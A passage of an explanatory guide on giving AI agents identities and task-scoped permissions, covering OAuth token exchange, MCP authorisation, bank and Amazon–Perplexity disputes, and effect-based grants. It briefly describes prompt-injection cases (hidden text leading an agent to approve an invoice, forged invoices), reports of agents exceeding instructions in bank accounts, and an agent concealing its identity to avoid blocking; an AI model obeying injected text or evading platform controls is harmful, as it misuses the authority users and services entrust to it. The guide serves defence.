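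To find the most important connections, Parisel scores each one by how widely the two agents' actions span the organisation. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth, in the organisation chart, of the smallest unit containing both, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. In the worked example, *F* is 1.75. Finance and Engineering meet one level below the top, so the distance between them is about 0.22, while resources that meet only at the top are 0.875 apart. The organisation chooses a threshold and keeps the connections that score at or above it. An agent's "effective autonomy" then consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

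In one of Parisel's cases, an agent that wants to read a resource submits evidence to a second agent, which decides whether to release the resource. Both agents stay within the limit on how much authority one agent may combine, but the first can influence the decision about its own access. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this.

The method screens for the worst case, so a connection doesn't prove that one agent will influence another. Parisel illustrates it only with an invented company. The distance also ignores the kind of operation, so reading a file and deleting it count the same. A small firm can skip the formula and draw arrows between its agents instead.

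The bookkeeper's drawing would have an arrow from the mail agent to the payment agent, because the mail agent identifies which invoices are valid and would still do so without any access to the payment session. Another arrow would lead to the mail agent from anyone who can email the firm. The table lists what the three agents can reach before the bookkeeper writes any grant.

| Route | What it opens now | What the task needs |
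|---|---|---|
| Mail session | Years of mail, and sending to anyone | This month's invoices, and one message to the accountant |
| Payment session | Whatever the bookkeeper can do there, unless the service asks for a code | Valid invoices up to $500 each and $2,000 in total |
| Other open sessions | Every other site still signed in | Nothing |
| Stored tokens and keys | Unknown until someone searches the machine and checks each one | Nothing beyond mail and payments |
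| Files and tools on the shared machine | Other agents' files and saved logins, and any command the account can run | The invoices and the summary |
| Network | Any address the machine can reach | The mail and payment services, and the model's own service |
| Password resets by email | Every account that accepts a link sent to this mailbox | Nothing |
| Mail agent's influence on the payment agent | Payment of a forged invoice marked as valid | A list of invoices that something else checks before payment |

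## Choose whose identity the agent acts under

The bookkeeper now has a list of what the three agents can reach and must decide whose identity they will use with the mail and payment services. A service looks up rights by identity and records the same identity in its log, so the choice affects what an agent can do, who appears to have done it, and how easily the firm can cut the agent off.

An agent can use the person's own session, carry a token that names both the person and the agent, or have its own account.

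| Identity | What the service sees | What its log shows | What the firm can revoke separately | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's session | Only the user | The user did everything | The session, if the agent has one to itself | The service offers no other way in, and the user watches a short task with little at stake |
| A token naming both | The user and the agent | Which agent acted, and for whom | This agent's access on behalf of this user | The agent works with one person's data or money, and the service supports such tokens |
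| The agent's own account | Only the agent | The agent acted, but not who asked | The account, which cuts off everyone who uses the agent | The work belongs to the organisation, and everyone who can instruct the agent may do all that the account can |

### The user's session

An agent that works in the bookkeeper's session impersonates the bookkeeper. If the payment agent pays the forged $480 invoice this way, the bank's log will list the bookkeeper as the payer.

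When an agent acts under a person's identity, the service can't treat the two differently. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Charlie, whose research agent uses Charlie's subscription to a database of academic papers. When the agent downloads hundreds of papers for a literature review, the database service takes this for an attack or scraping and temporarily locks the account, so Charlie can't use it either. If the service could recognise the agent, it could slow the agent down without locking Charlie out.

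An agent can impersonate a user with limited access. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues point out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a token can allow impersonation for only a few kinds of operation, for a short time or even for a single use. A browser session rarely has such limits. If a site offers nothing better, the agent should at least have its own browser profile and sign in there separately. On sites that list sessions individually, the bookkeeper can then end the agent's session and stay signed in.

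### An account for the agent

The firm could instead create a mailbox for the mail agent and forward incoming invoices to it. The agent would have no access to the years of old mail, the accountant would see that the summary came from an agent, and the firm could close the mailbox without affecting the bookkeeper's.

This works because the mailbox contains so little. If other people start using the agent, each may need more permissions, and any the firm adds for one of them are available to all. The service's log won't show which of them gave an instruction, so the firm has to record that itself.

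Developers often give the agent an API key, a long-lived token that identifies a program, instead of an account. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that using OAuth for agents without modification leads either to broad keys of this kind or to impersonation, and that both destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. This slightly overstates the problem, because an ordinary OAuth token can already carry the identifier of the application that requested it. But thousands of people may run agents through the same application, so the identifier doesn't single out one agent.

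### How a delegated token works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a standard way to name both parties. It is the Token Exchange extension to OAuth that Jones and colleagues wrote. In the invoice example it could work like this:

1. The bookkeeper signs in to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the mail service, and agrees that the mail agent may read mail. The server issues a token that identifies the bookkeeper. A field called `may_act` can name the mail agent as someone allowed to act for the bookkeeper.
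2. The mail agent's software obtains a second token, which identifies the agent.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorisation server and specifies the service and scope it wants.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for this bookkeeper. It then issues a new, signed token that identifies both.
5. The software attaches the new token to each request. The mail service checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended service and the scope before it decides whether to carry out the request.

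Once decoded, the new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.firm.example",
  "sub": "bookkeeper@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent-01@firm.example" },
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "nbf": 1796119800,
  "exp": 1796120100
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the bookkeeper, and the actor, `act`, is the agent making the request on the bookkeeper's behalf. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token (its audience), the scope, and the start and end of the token's validity in seconds since 1970. This token is valid for five minutes.

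If the software leaves out the agent's token in step 3, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which has no actor field. A product that advertises token exchange may therefore still impersonate its users, which you can quickly check by decoding one of its tokens. The actor field can also list earlier agents in a chain, but services must ignore that history when they decide on access.

The language model doesn't need access to any of these tokens. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, offers a "Token Vault" that obtains, stores and renews tokens for outside services such as Google and Slack, so the agent never handles them directly.

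### Limit what a stolen token can do

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. A short lifetime limits how long a thief has access, and the sample tokens in the standard last for a minute or an hour. Expiry also matters because the exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old ones. If the bookkeeper cancels the original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. A short lifetime helps less if the thief also gets a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect servers to issue refresh tokens in an exchange only when the work has to continue without the user.

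The audience field binds a token to one service, so the payment service should refuse a token made for the mail service. It's best to request a separate token for each service, because a request that lists several services and scopes covers every scope at every service. If the mail agent asked for "read" and "send" at both the mail and payment services, and both used those labels, it could get a token for sending money.

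A token can also be bound to one holder. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), another IETF standard, does this with a pair of keys. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key, and the agent's software signs a fresh proof with the private key for every request. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the proof. But on the bookkeeper's shared machine, another agent might be able to read the private key too.

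None of these measures protects against prompt injection, because a misled agent is still using its own token at the service the token was issued for.

### Require both the user and the agent to have the right

Once a service knows both identities, it can apply an intersection rule, which allows an action only if both the user's permissions and the agent's grant allow it. The bookkeeper may pay any amount and the payment agent may pay up to $500, so the agent can pay up to $500 when acting for the bookkeeper. If a junior clerk with a $100 limit uses the same agent, the limit is $100.

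*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) similarly requires the system to check every action against the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits through delegation at the time of the request. It also lets an agent act only when a user has delegated something to it.

If a system checks only the agent's rights and not the user's, people can use the agent to get access they don't have themselves. Suppose a firm gives a reporting agent its own account with access to the whole payroll so it can answer managers' questions. A junior employee asks it what the finance director earns. The payroll system checks the agent's rights and returns the figure. The agent has become a confused deputy, although nobody injected a prompt or stole a token. Under the intersection rule, the system would also check the junior employee's rights and refuse.

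Checking only the person's rights, and not the agent's, causes the opposite problem. Suppose a finance director asks an agent to compare offers from suppliers, and the agent inherits all the director's rights, including the right to approve payments of $100,000. One supplier's offer contains hidden text telling the agent to approve an invoice. The agent approves it, and the payment goes through because the director has the right to approve it. The task required only reading, so the agent's own rights should not have included approvals.

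The rule can't catch everything, because it applies to one action at a time. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to tell whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources. For example, a junior employee may be allowed to see each department's staff list and its total pay. If a department has only one member, an agent that combines the two reveals that person's salary, although both reads were permitted.

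A token that names both parties doesn't guarantee that the service applies the rule. Under the Token Exchange standard, services consider the subject and the current actor, but each deployment sets its own policy. A service could log the agent's name and still let the agent do everything the user may do. In that case, the firm needs its own enforcement point between the agent and the service.

### Three linked tokens

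South and colleagues proposed a way to tell services about agents in January 2025. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a widely used extension of OAuth through which a service can confirm who has logged in. South and colleagues have the user sign in to an identity provider, register the agent there, and then authorise it. The process involves three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same one that people already use to log in to websites.
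- The agent's ID token contains a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's abilities and limits.
- The delegation token states that this user has authorised this agent. It refers to the other two, for example by a hash (a short code computed from their contents), and should specify when it expires or where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

A service verifies all three before granting access. In the telemedicine example, the portal could check the agent's token, find that the agent can't process video, and ask a person to review the recording. A user could also give an assistant separate credentials for work and personal use, so that services reject an attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

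The user signs the delegation token, whereas in Token Exchange the authorisation server issues the token that names both parties. The signature is meant to show that the user knowingly granted the listed rights. It is weak evidence of this if the signing key is on the machine where the agent runs, because an agent that can use the key can grant itself rights.

As an alternative, South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a service can check without always relying on one central identity provider. These can reveal less about the user, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewal and revocation. They suggest combining these credentials with OpenID Connect may be the most practical option. They propose a design but report no trial of it. Their case for reusing login systems that services already run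 is convincing, but each service would still need an update to read the new tokens.

### What MCP asks for

Agents now use OAuth most often through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Download counts don't show how many servers check tokens properly, and MCP makes authorisation optional.

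When a remote server requires authorisation, the agent's software first sends a request without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a description that identifies its authorisation server, usually along with the scopes the request needs. The software opens a browser, the user approves, and the authorisation server issues a token, which the software then sends with every request. MCP servers that communicate with the agent as programs on the same machine don't use this procedure. They take credentials from their environment, so the inventory of stored tokens is where to find out what they can do.

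Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the software to name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server to reject tokens meant for other servers. The server also must not pass the agent's token to another service. Tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it, according to the accompanying security requirements (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server doesn't specify scopes, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the user depends on the server's developers to keep it that way.

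The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol included six changes to authorisation. The most important for security concerns mix-up attacks, in which a program that uses many authorisation servers confuses a malicious one with an honest one. The program now records which server it is using and compares that name with the one in the response, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

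The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still has no standard way for a server to recognise an individual agent. Its August 2026 roadmap says that authorisation is designed around a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents whose user isn't present. The roadmap lists DPoP, agent identity and standard token exchange as work still to do.

Organisations can already use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that the protocol's maintainers have declared stable. An administrator decides which MCP servers employees may use, and the employer's identity provider grants access at login according to each person's groups and roles. Anthropic supports the extension, as do Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and servers from companies such as Atlassian and Figma. Okta was the first identity provider to support it.

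The extension would help with the payroll case, since the junior employee's role would determine the access. It does less for the finance director, whose agent gets access through the director's role unless the administrator also limits what agents may do. The extension removes the consent screen for each server, so employees no longer decide which servers to connect.

### Does OAuth fit agents?

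Chen and colleagues object that OAuth mainly assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed list of permissions at the start. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks the calendar and the weather and looks for a park. On Tuesday afternoon Alice receives a request for permission to book a park and write to the calendar.

By then Alice may have forgotten the context, and she can't tell from a bare list of scopes whether the request comes from a fraudster. She can only grant or deny it. She has no standard way to ask which park it is or whether there's a fee, and no single command to cancel every token connected with the picnic. The scopes also can't express conditions such as a limit of 100 downloads an hour.

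Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, reply that OAuth can handle such cases if developers combine its extensions. Their token names the user as subject and the agent as actor. It carries a rule instead of a bare scope, such as "allow adding to the cart if the amount is at most 50", and the service evaluates this rule at each request. When the server needs the user's consent, it gives the agent a link for the user to open, and the agent checks back until the user has decided. The server then signs a record of what it displayed and how the user confirmed it.

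This solves much of the problem in the picnic example, since Alice could see the park and the price and approve exactly that booking. Liu and colleagues say they define no new protocol mechanisms, but four of their six components are companion drafts, including those for the rules and the record of consent. They make a good case that a solution can be built within OAuth, but not that the adopted standards are sufficient today. Services would also have to install software that evaluates the rules.

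Even the existing actor field isn't ready for general use. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that the specifications don't define a consistent way to use the field across different kinds of token, or to indicate what kind of actor it names.

Ibrahim and Li's more basic objection is that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while an agent's situation changes. They would keep delegations in a live record that the system checks at every request. An employee could then let an agent read email only while the agent is inside the company network. They support the design with proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models, but not with results from agents in real use. The rules that Liu and colleagues put in tokens can also depend on the time or the amount, so the two approaches are closer than the objection suggests. Under either approach, someone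 still has to decide what to do when a need arises that nobody foresaw.

Ordinary OAuth consent is adequate for the bookkeeper, who is at the desk and wants three familiar things done, if the scopes are narrow enough. The objection is stronger for tasks that run for days.

### Which of these are standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation and how to link an agent's identity to a person's. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has posted a summary of the comments and is inviting more on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI).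 It plans a demonstration project and eventually a practice guide.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper cites the proposal by South and colleagues, as well as drafts for agents that act on behalf of users.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange and DPoP | Adopted IETF standards | Issuing tokens, naming user and agent, binding a token to its holder |
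| OpenID Connect | Adopted OpenID Foundation standard | Confirming who has logged in |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft, which MCP already follows | An updated version of OAuth |
| MCP authorisation | Published MCP specification, optional | Access to remote MCP servers |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable MCP extension, optional | Central control by an employer |
| Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; McGuinness | Individual drafts submitted to the IETF | Gaps in OAuth, a combined framework, use of the actor field |
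| South and colleagues | Research proposal | Three linked tokens |
| Booth and colleagues | NIST concept paper | Questions for a planned project |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | White paper | Identity and authorisation for agents |

Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A vendor that claims to follow one of these drafts may therefore be following a text that will change or disappear.

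### Identities for the three agents

The bookkeeper should start with the payment agent, which can do the most damage. The best choice is a token that names both the user and the agent, if the payment service accepts such tokens and can enforce a separate limit for the agent. Otherwise, some business accounts let the owner add a user with a separate payment limit. The firm could set up such a user for the agent if the service allows agents and only the bookkeeper can instruct this one. If neither option is possible, the agent can prepare the payments and the bookkeeper can make them, which is safer than giving the agent the bookkeeper's session.

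The mail agent can have its own mailbox that receives forwarded invoices, or a read-only token for the bookkeeper's mail. The token doesn't let it send mail, so it would also need a way to send the summary to the accountant and nobody else. The coordinator only divides up the work and needs no identity at either service.

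## Find out whether the service accepts the agent

None of these identities helps if the payment service doesn't accept agents. The bookkeeper can allow the payment agent to use the firm's account, but the service runs the account and has its own rules about who may operate it. An agent may therefore need permission from both the user and the service.

A successful login doesn't show that the service accepts the agent. The service may not have noticed the agent, and it can lock the account when it does. The bookkeeper should read the account agreement for clauses on sharing passwords, automated access, people or programs acting for the customer, and who is responsible for losses. The service's help pages may describe an official way to connect an agent. If neither mentions agents, it's worth asking the service in writing and keeping the answer.

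### What a service can object to

Shared passwords are the most obvious problem. A service can't tell an agent with the customer's password from a thief with the same password, and the customer can take the password back only by changing it. A JPMorgan spokesperson said customers should never share a password with any person or thing, according to *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of reporting by the news site Axios.

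Services also object to automation that doesn't identify itself, as when the research database mistook Charlie's literature review for an attack.

An agent adds another party to a transaction, which complicates decades-old rules about who pays when something goes wrong, according to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks that now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes the banks' statements more cautiously, as warnings that customers could be held responsible. If the payment agent pays the forged $480 invoice from an account with such terms, the firm should expect to bear the loss.

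Finally, a service may lose direct contact with its customers. A shop can't tempt an agent with recommendations as easily as it can a person, and an agent that compares interest rates may move a customer's savings elsewhere. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK.

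### JPMorgan's refusal

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting in them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on October 13, 2026, that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). His wording leaves room for agents the bank might approve later.

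A spokesperson described the rule more narrowly to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. The bank blocks outside agents when it detects them trying to gain access by obtaining a customer's credentials, but it still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, companies that connect bank accounts to other apps.

To share data this way, the customer signs in at the bank and chooses which accounts to share. The app receives specific information from those accounts but never the password, and the customer can see and control which apps have access, according to J.P. Morgan's website. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, connects to accounts through one such provider, Plaid, and can read balances, transactions, investments and mortgage information. Under JPMorgan's policy, an agent may therefore be able to read an account through a connector,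 but it can't sign in as the customer and make a payment.

The public evidence for the safety argument is mixed. Axios reported that banks had found agents in customers' accounts and that some seemed to go beyond their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify those detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Hong also mentions a criminal campaign in which three agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations, but a campaign of break-ins is weak evidence about assistants that customers choose to use. The experiments on prompt injection and overstepping are more relevant because they involve agents with legitimate access.

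JPMorgan also has commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Dimon said the bank was building its own tools to protect customers. McDonald (2026) reports in *JPMorgan intends to make money movement easier in 2026* that in April 2026 the bank was working on "Smart Cash", a feature to move customers' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. An outside agent could do much the same job but send the money to a competitor. The bank also charges Plaid for data under a September 2025 deal, and it wouldn't earn that fee from an agent that logged in with a password. The risk to customers may still be real, and Abdullahi (2026) reports restrictions at other major US banks in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*.

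### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

A bank can refuse an agent it detects, but Amazon had trouble detecting one made by the AI company Perplexity and went to court over it. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

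Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it objected again after the launch. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it. These facts come from the appeal court's opinion by Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

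Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the access because its servers direct the Assistant, which Perplexity had compared to an efficient human shopper. Amazon relied on a 2016 decision by the same appeals court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this decision, a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their logins.

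Perplexity replied that the Assistant acts for the user and has no intent of its own. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout, and said Perplexity's servers never enter Amazon's. It called Amazon's reading of the law an "alarming expansion", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

The courts have ruled on whether to stop the Assistant while the lawsuit continues:

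- **March 2026:** The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity, after indicating that it was a close call. It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then put the order on hold during the appeal.
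- **August 4, 2026:** A panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.
- **September 10, 2026:** The Ninth Circuit left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported.

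The panel's decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The federal law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The panel treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the user accesses Amazon's system with its help. In its view, Perplexity did not also access the system merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

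The ruling doesn't require Amazon to accept agents. The panel found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A user who breaks those terms could presumably lose their account, even if nobody has broken the hacking law.

The ruling may also be less relevant to agents in the cloud. The panel relied on a technical description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), in which only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. When an agent uses a browser on a remote machine, that machine contacts the website. The panel did not decide whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. *Amazon loses injunction blocking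 Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) also limits the practical result to agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The bookkeeper's agents run on a rented cloud machine, so the firm shouldn't assume that the ruling covers them.

### Ways to get the agent accepted

Some services already offer agents partial access. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers can use these assistants to analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan and place trades, but have to approve each trade. The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. The table shows how similar arrangements could work for the invoices, if the payment service offered them.

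| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Use in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only connector | Read information from the accounts the user selects | Check whether the firm has already paid an invoice |
| Connector with approval | Prepare transactions for the user to confirm | Prepare the month's payments for the bookkeeper to approve |
| Agent that identifies itself | Whatever the service allows that agent to do | Pay up to $500 per invoice, while the bookkeeper keeps a higher limit |
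| Signed payment mandate | Make a payment that matches what the user signed | Pay $480 to one named supplier and nobody else |

Identification works only if the service can trust it. A program can put any text in its user-agent string, so the string identifies only agents that report it truthfully. The delegated tokens discussed earlier are more reliable because the service can check a signature. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy for personal agents. It is meant to cover how an agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task.

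A payment mandate, as in Google's protocol for agent payments, is a signed statement of what the user has agreed to pay. For one invoice, the process could work like this:

1. The payment agent fills in the supplier's account, the amount, the invoice number and an expiry date.
2. The bookkeeper checks these details on a phone and signs them with a key stored there.
3. The agent sends the signed mandate to the payment service.
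4. The service checks the signature and whether anyone has used the mandate before, then pays exactly that amount to that account.

If a prompt injection later leads the agent to change the account number, the signature no longer matches and the service refuses the payment. A second attempt to pay the same invoice also fails, because the service has already used the mandate. As with a signed delegation token, the signing key has to stay off the shared machine.

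A mandate can't show that an invoice is genuine. If the bookkeeper signs one for the forged $480 invoice, the service will pay it. The agent should therefore take the supplier's account number from the firm's own records, never from the invoice. The bookkeeper could also sign one broader mandate for any known supplier up to $500, which saves time but lets the agent choose which supplier to pay. In either case, the service would have to keep a running total to enforce the $2,000 limit.

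### Should platforms decide which agents to admit?

Users and rival companies have good reason to distrust a platform that chooses which agents may enter, because it may be protecting its own agents. Amazon launched agent products in 2025, the year it sued Perplexity. A shopper left with only Amazon's agent might never hear about a lower price at another shop. The Ninth Circuit panel accepted part of this argument, writing that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

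Platforms reply that they have to pay for the traffic and secure it. According to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025), JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests for customer data from outside companies in June 2025, and customers had initiated only 13% of them. Much of the rest reportedly helped developers improve their products or prevent fraud, so some of it may have benefited customers. The figures come from the bank and concern data connectors, but an agent that checks an account all day would also add to the traffic.

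Customers also may not understand what they have agreed to. JPMorganChase's *Open banking should be built on trust* cites a survey by The Clearing House, which large banks own. In it, 78% of people who use financial apps didn't know that data companies regularly collect their data even after they close or delete the app. The banking system may also be at risk. An economist quoted in the Axios reporting warned that agents could cause a bank run if they all moved their users' deposits to better-paying accounts at once.

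Amazon's evidence of harm was weaker. Amazon told the court that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. The panel found the first harm rather abstract, since users had chosen the Assistant themselves. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The platforms' strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves, because platforms need to recognize agents to set separate limits and keep separate records for them. But a platform can also use this information to shut out a competitor, and Perplexity's agent would have been easy to block if it had identified itself. Agent makers would have less reason to hide their agents if more services admitted outside agents under fixed limits, as Scalable Capital does.

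## Write a grant that fits the task

Once the mail and payment services can recognise the three agents and will accept requests from them, the bookkeeper still has to decide what each agent may do there. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at set-up, covering every tool its role might need, and that the agent holds all of them during every task. An agent with the role of "bookkeeping assistant" could then read any invoice, pay any supplier and send mail to anyone, whatever its task.

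The bookkeeper asked for much less. For each verb in the request, a task grant states what the agent may act on, who may receive the result, how much the agent may spend and when the permission ends. "Find this month's invoices" becomes permission to read messages that reached one mailbox since December 1. "Pay the valid ones" becomes permission to pay known suppliers within two limits, and "send a summary" becomes permission to send one message to one address.

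### Permissions and effects

Wei and Xiong recommend writing grants in terms of effects, which are consequences such as the accountant learning what the summary contains, rather than permissions to use interfaces such as the mail service's "send" function. An effect consists of an action and a resource, plus the recipients and the amount where these apply. This matters because using the same interface can have very different consequences. For example, permission to use a payment tool covers paying $50 to the usual stationer as well as $5,000 to a stranger.

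Their grant is a list of eight parts, γ = ⟨issuer, subject, task, *C*, *O*, *X*, Δ, version⟩. The bookkeeper's grant could look like this:

| Part | Content for the invoices |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The bookkeeper |
| Subject | The coordinator |
| Task | Pay this month's invoices and report the payments to the accountant |
| *C*, allowed effects | Read messages that reached the invoice mailbox since December 1, 2026. Pay suppliers on the firm's list, up to $500 per invoice. Disclose the summary to the accountant's address |
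| *O*, obligations to meet first | Before a payment, check that the firm hasn't already paid this invoice. Before sending, check that the summary holds only suppliers, invoice numbers, amounts and payment status |
| *X*, sources that may fill in details | Only the supplier list may supply account numbers. An invoice may supply its own number and amount |
| Δ, conditions and end | $2,000 in total and one summary. The coordinator may pass parts of the grant on, but the agents that receive them may not. The grant ends when the summary has gone out, or at 6 p.m. on the day of issue |
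| Version | 1 |

The rule on account numbers stops the forged $480 invoice from sending money to a stranger. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name could still make the firm overpay that supplier, because the grant takes the amount from the invoice. A firm with purchase orders could take the amount from those instead.

The $2,000 limit applies only to this grant. If the bookkeeper issues the same grant four times in a month, the agents may spend up to $8,000. Wei and Xiong would therefore also keep a running total across all of a person's grants.

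### The authority test

Before a plan runs, a component outside the model compares it with the grant. Wei and Xiong call the plan π and the record of what has happened so far σ. Each call to a service has an "effect contract", κ(*c*), a signed list of everything the call *c* could cause. The plan may go ahead if four conditions hold:

1. **Ê(π) ⊆ *C***. All the effects that the plan could have, according to the contracts, are among the allowed effects.
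2. **κ(*c*) ⊆ *C* for every call *c***. The enforcement point checks this again when each call is made, because the agent may have revised its plan or the service may have changed.
3. **The obligations are met, and the data may go where the plan sends it.**
4. **The record σ leaves room for the action.** The component sets the money aside before the payment goes out, so two agents can't both spend the last $300.

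Suppose the agents have already paid $1,700 and find a genuine invoice for $480 from a listed supplier. The payment meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because it would bring the total to $2,180.

The test also shows where "may send mail" loses the limit "this summary to this accountant". If the contract depends on the recipient, sending the summary to the accountant has the effect "disclose the summary to the accountant", which is in *C*. Sending it to Bob has an effect that is not in *C*, so the enforcement point refuses. If a mail service supports only the scope "may send mail", its contract for any message must be "may disclose anything to anyone". Under a strict test, the agent then can't write to the accountant. If the firm relaxes the test and accepts any valid token, the agent can also write to Bob.

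The solution is a gateway in front of the service that checks the arguments of each call (the recipient, amount and content). Developers may have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that by default they control which tools an agent can use but don't authorise individual calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that least privilege applies to what a tool returns to the model. The gateway could, for example, pass on only the invoices from each message.

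### Two plans for the same invoices

The agent's plan determines the access it needs, as with the report that an agent could write locally or through an outside service. Zhou and Zhang add that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another. Suppose the invoices arrive as scanned images:

- **Plan A** extracts the text with a program on the firm's own machine. It reads the invoices, pays the suppliers and sends the summary, and all of these effects are in the grant.
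- **Plan B** uploads the images to an online text-recognition service. It has the same effects and one more, the disclosure of the invoices to that service, which is not in the grant.

Only plan A meets the first condition of the test, even if plan B is faster and more accurate. In Wei and Xiong's design, the system offers plan A first. If the agent still requests plan B, the system presents it to the user as a larger grant and names the extra disclosure. The user then knows the job can be done without that disclosure.

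Fitting the grant to the task works best when the agent can plan the whole task in advance. Otherwise, the grant has to allow some exploration, and the check on each call is then the main limit on what the agent can access.

### Which tool an agent picks

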